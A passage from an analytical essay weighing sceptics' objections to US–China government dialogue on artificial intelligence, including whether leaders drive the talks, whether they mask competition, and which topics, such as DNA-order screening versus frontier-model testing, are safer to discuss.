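Sceptics can also attribute each step to the leaders themselves. Biden and Xi agreed to the Geneva talks, and Trump and Xi to the dialogue that followed. Bessent told the National Committee that work on the new round had begun on Trump's instructions, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). Even Chan, who has contributed to the Brookings–Tsinghua work, thinks an official dialogue "matters a lot" because a "green light from the top in China" lets others start talking. That suggests official talks may help the unofficial ones more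 than the reverse.

The sceptics' more serious charge is that talks of either kind let governments look responsible while they keep competing. Trump can point to a dialogue with China while opposing regulation, and Xi can call for human control while Chinese developers publish ever stronger open-weight models. There is some truth in this, since a government that only wanted to appear cooperative would not have needed to do much more than these two did. They announced a channel without saying who would answer it, and a dialogue whose next round apparently didn't take place on time.

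Critics also worry about what the other side learns, and some of the best evidence for their concern comes from a supporter of the talks. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience in July that dialogue gives Americans "visibility into where China is going" with AI. Chu asked whether Washington wanted to cut itself off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, or from working out how to exploit them. A Chinese official could make the same case to Beijing. If both are right, each country gains some knowledge and gives some away, and the balance depends on who has more to hide. For AI that is probably the United States, whose companies still have the strongest models.

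That is a good reason to choose the subjects carefully, and it favors the biological agenda, which officials have so far not taken up. An American who explains to a Chinese colleague how suppliers check DNA orders reveals very little about how to build a better AI model. Comparing methods for testing the most advanced systems, which the governments did put on their agenda, risks revealing much more.
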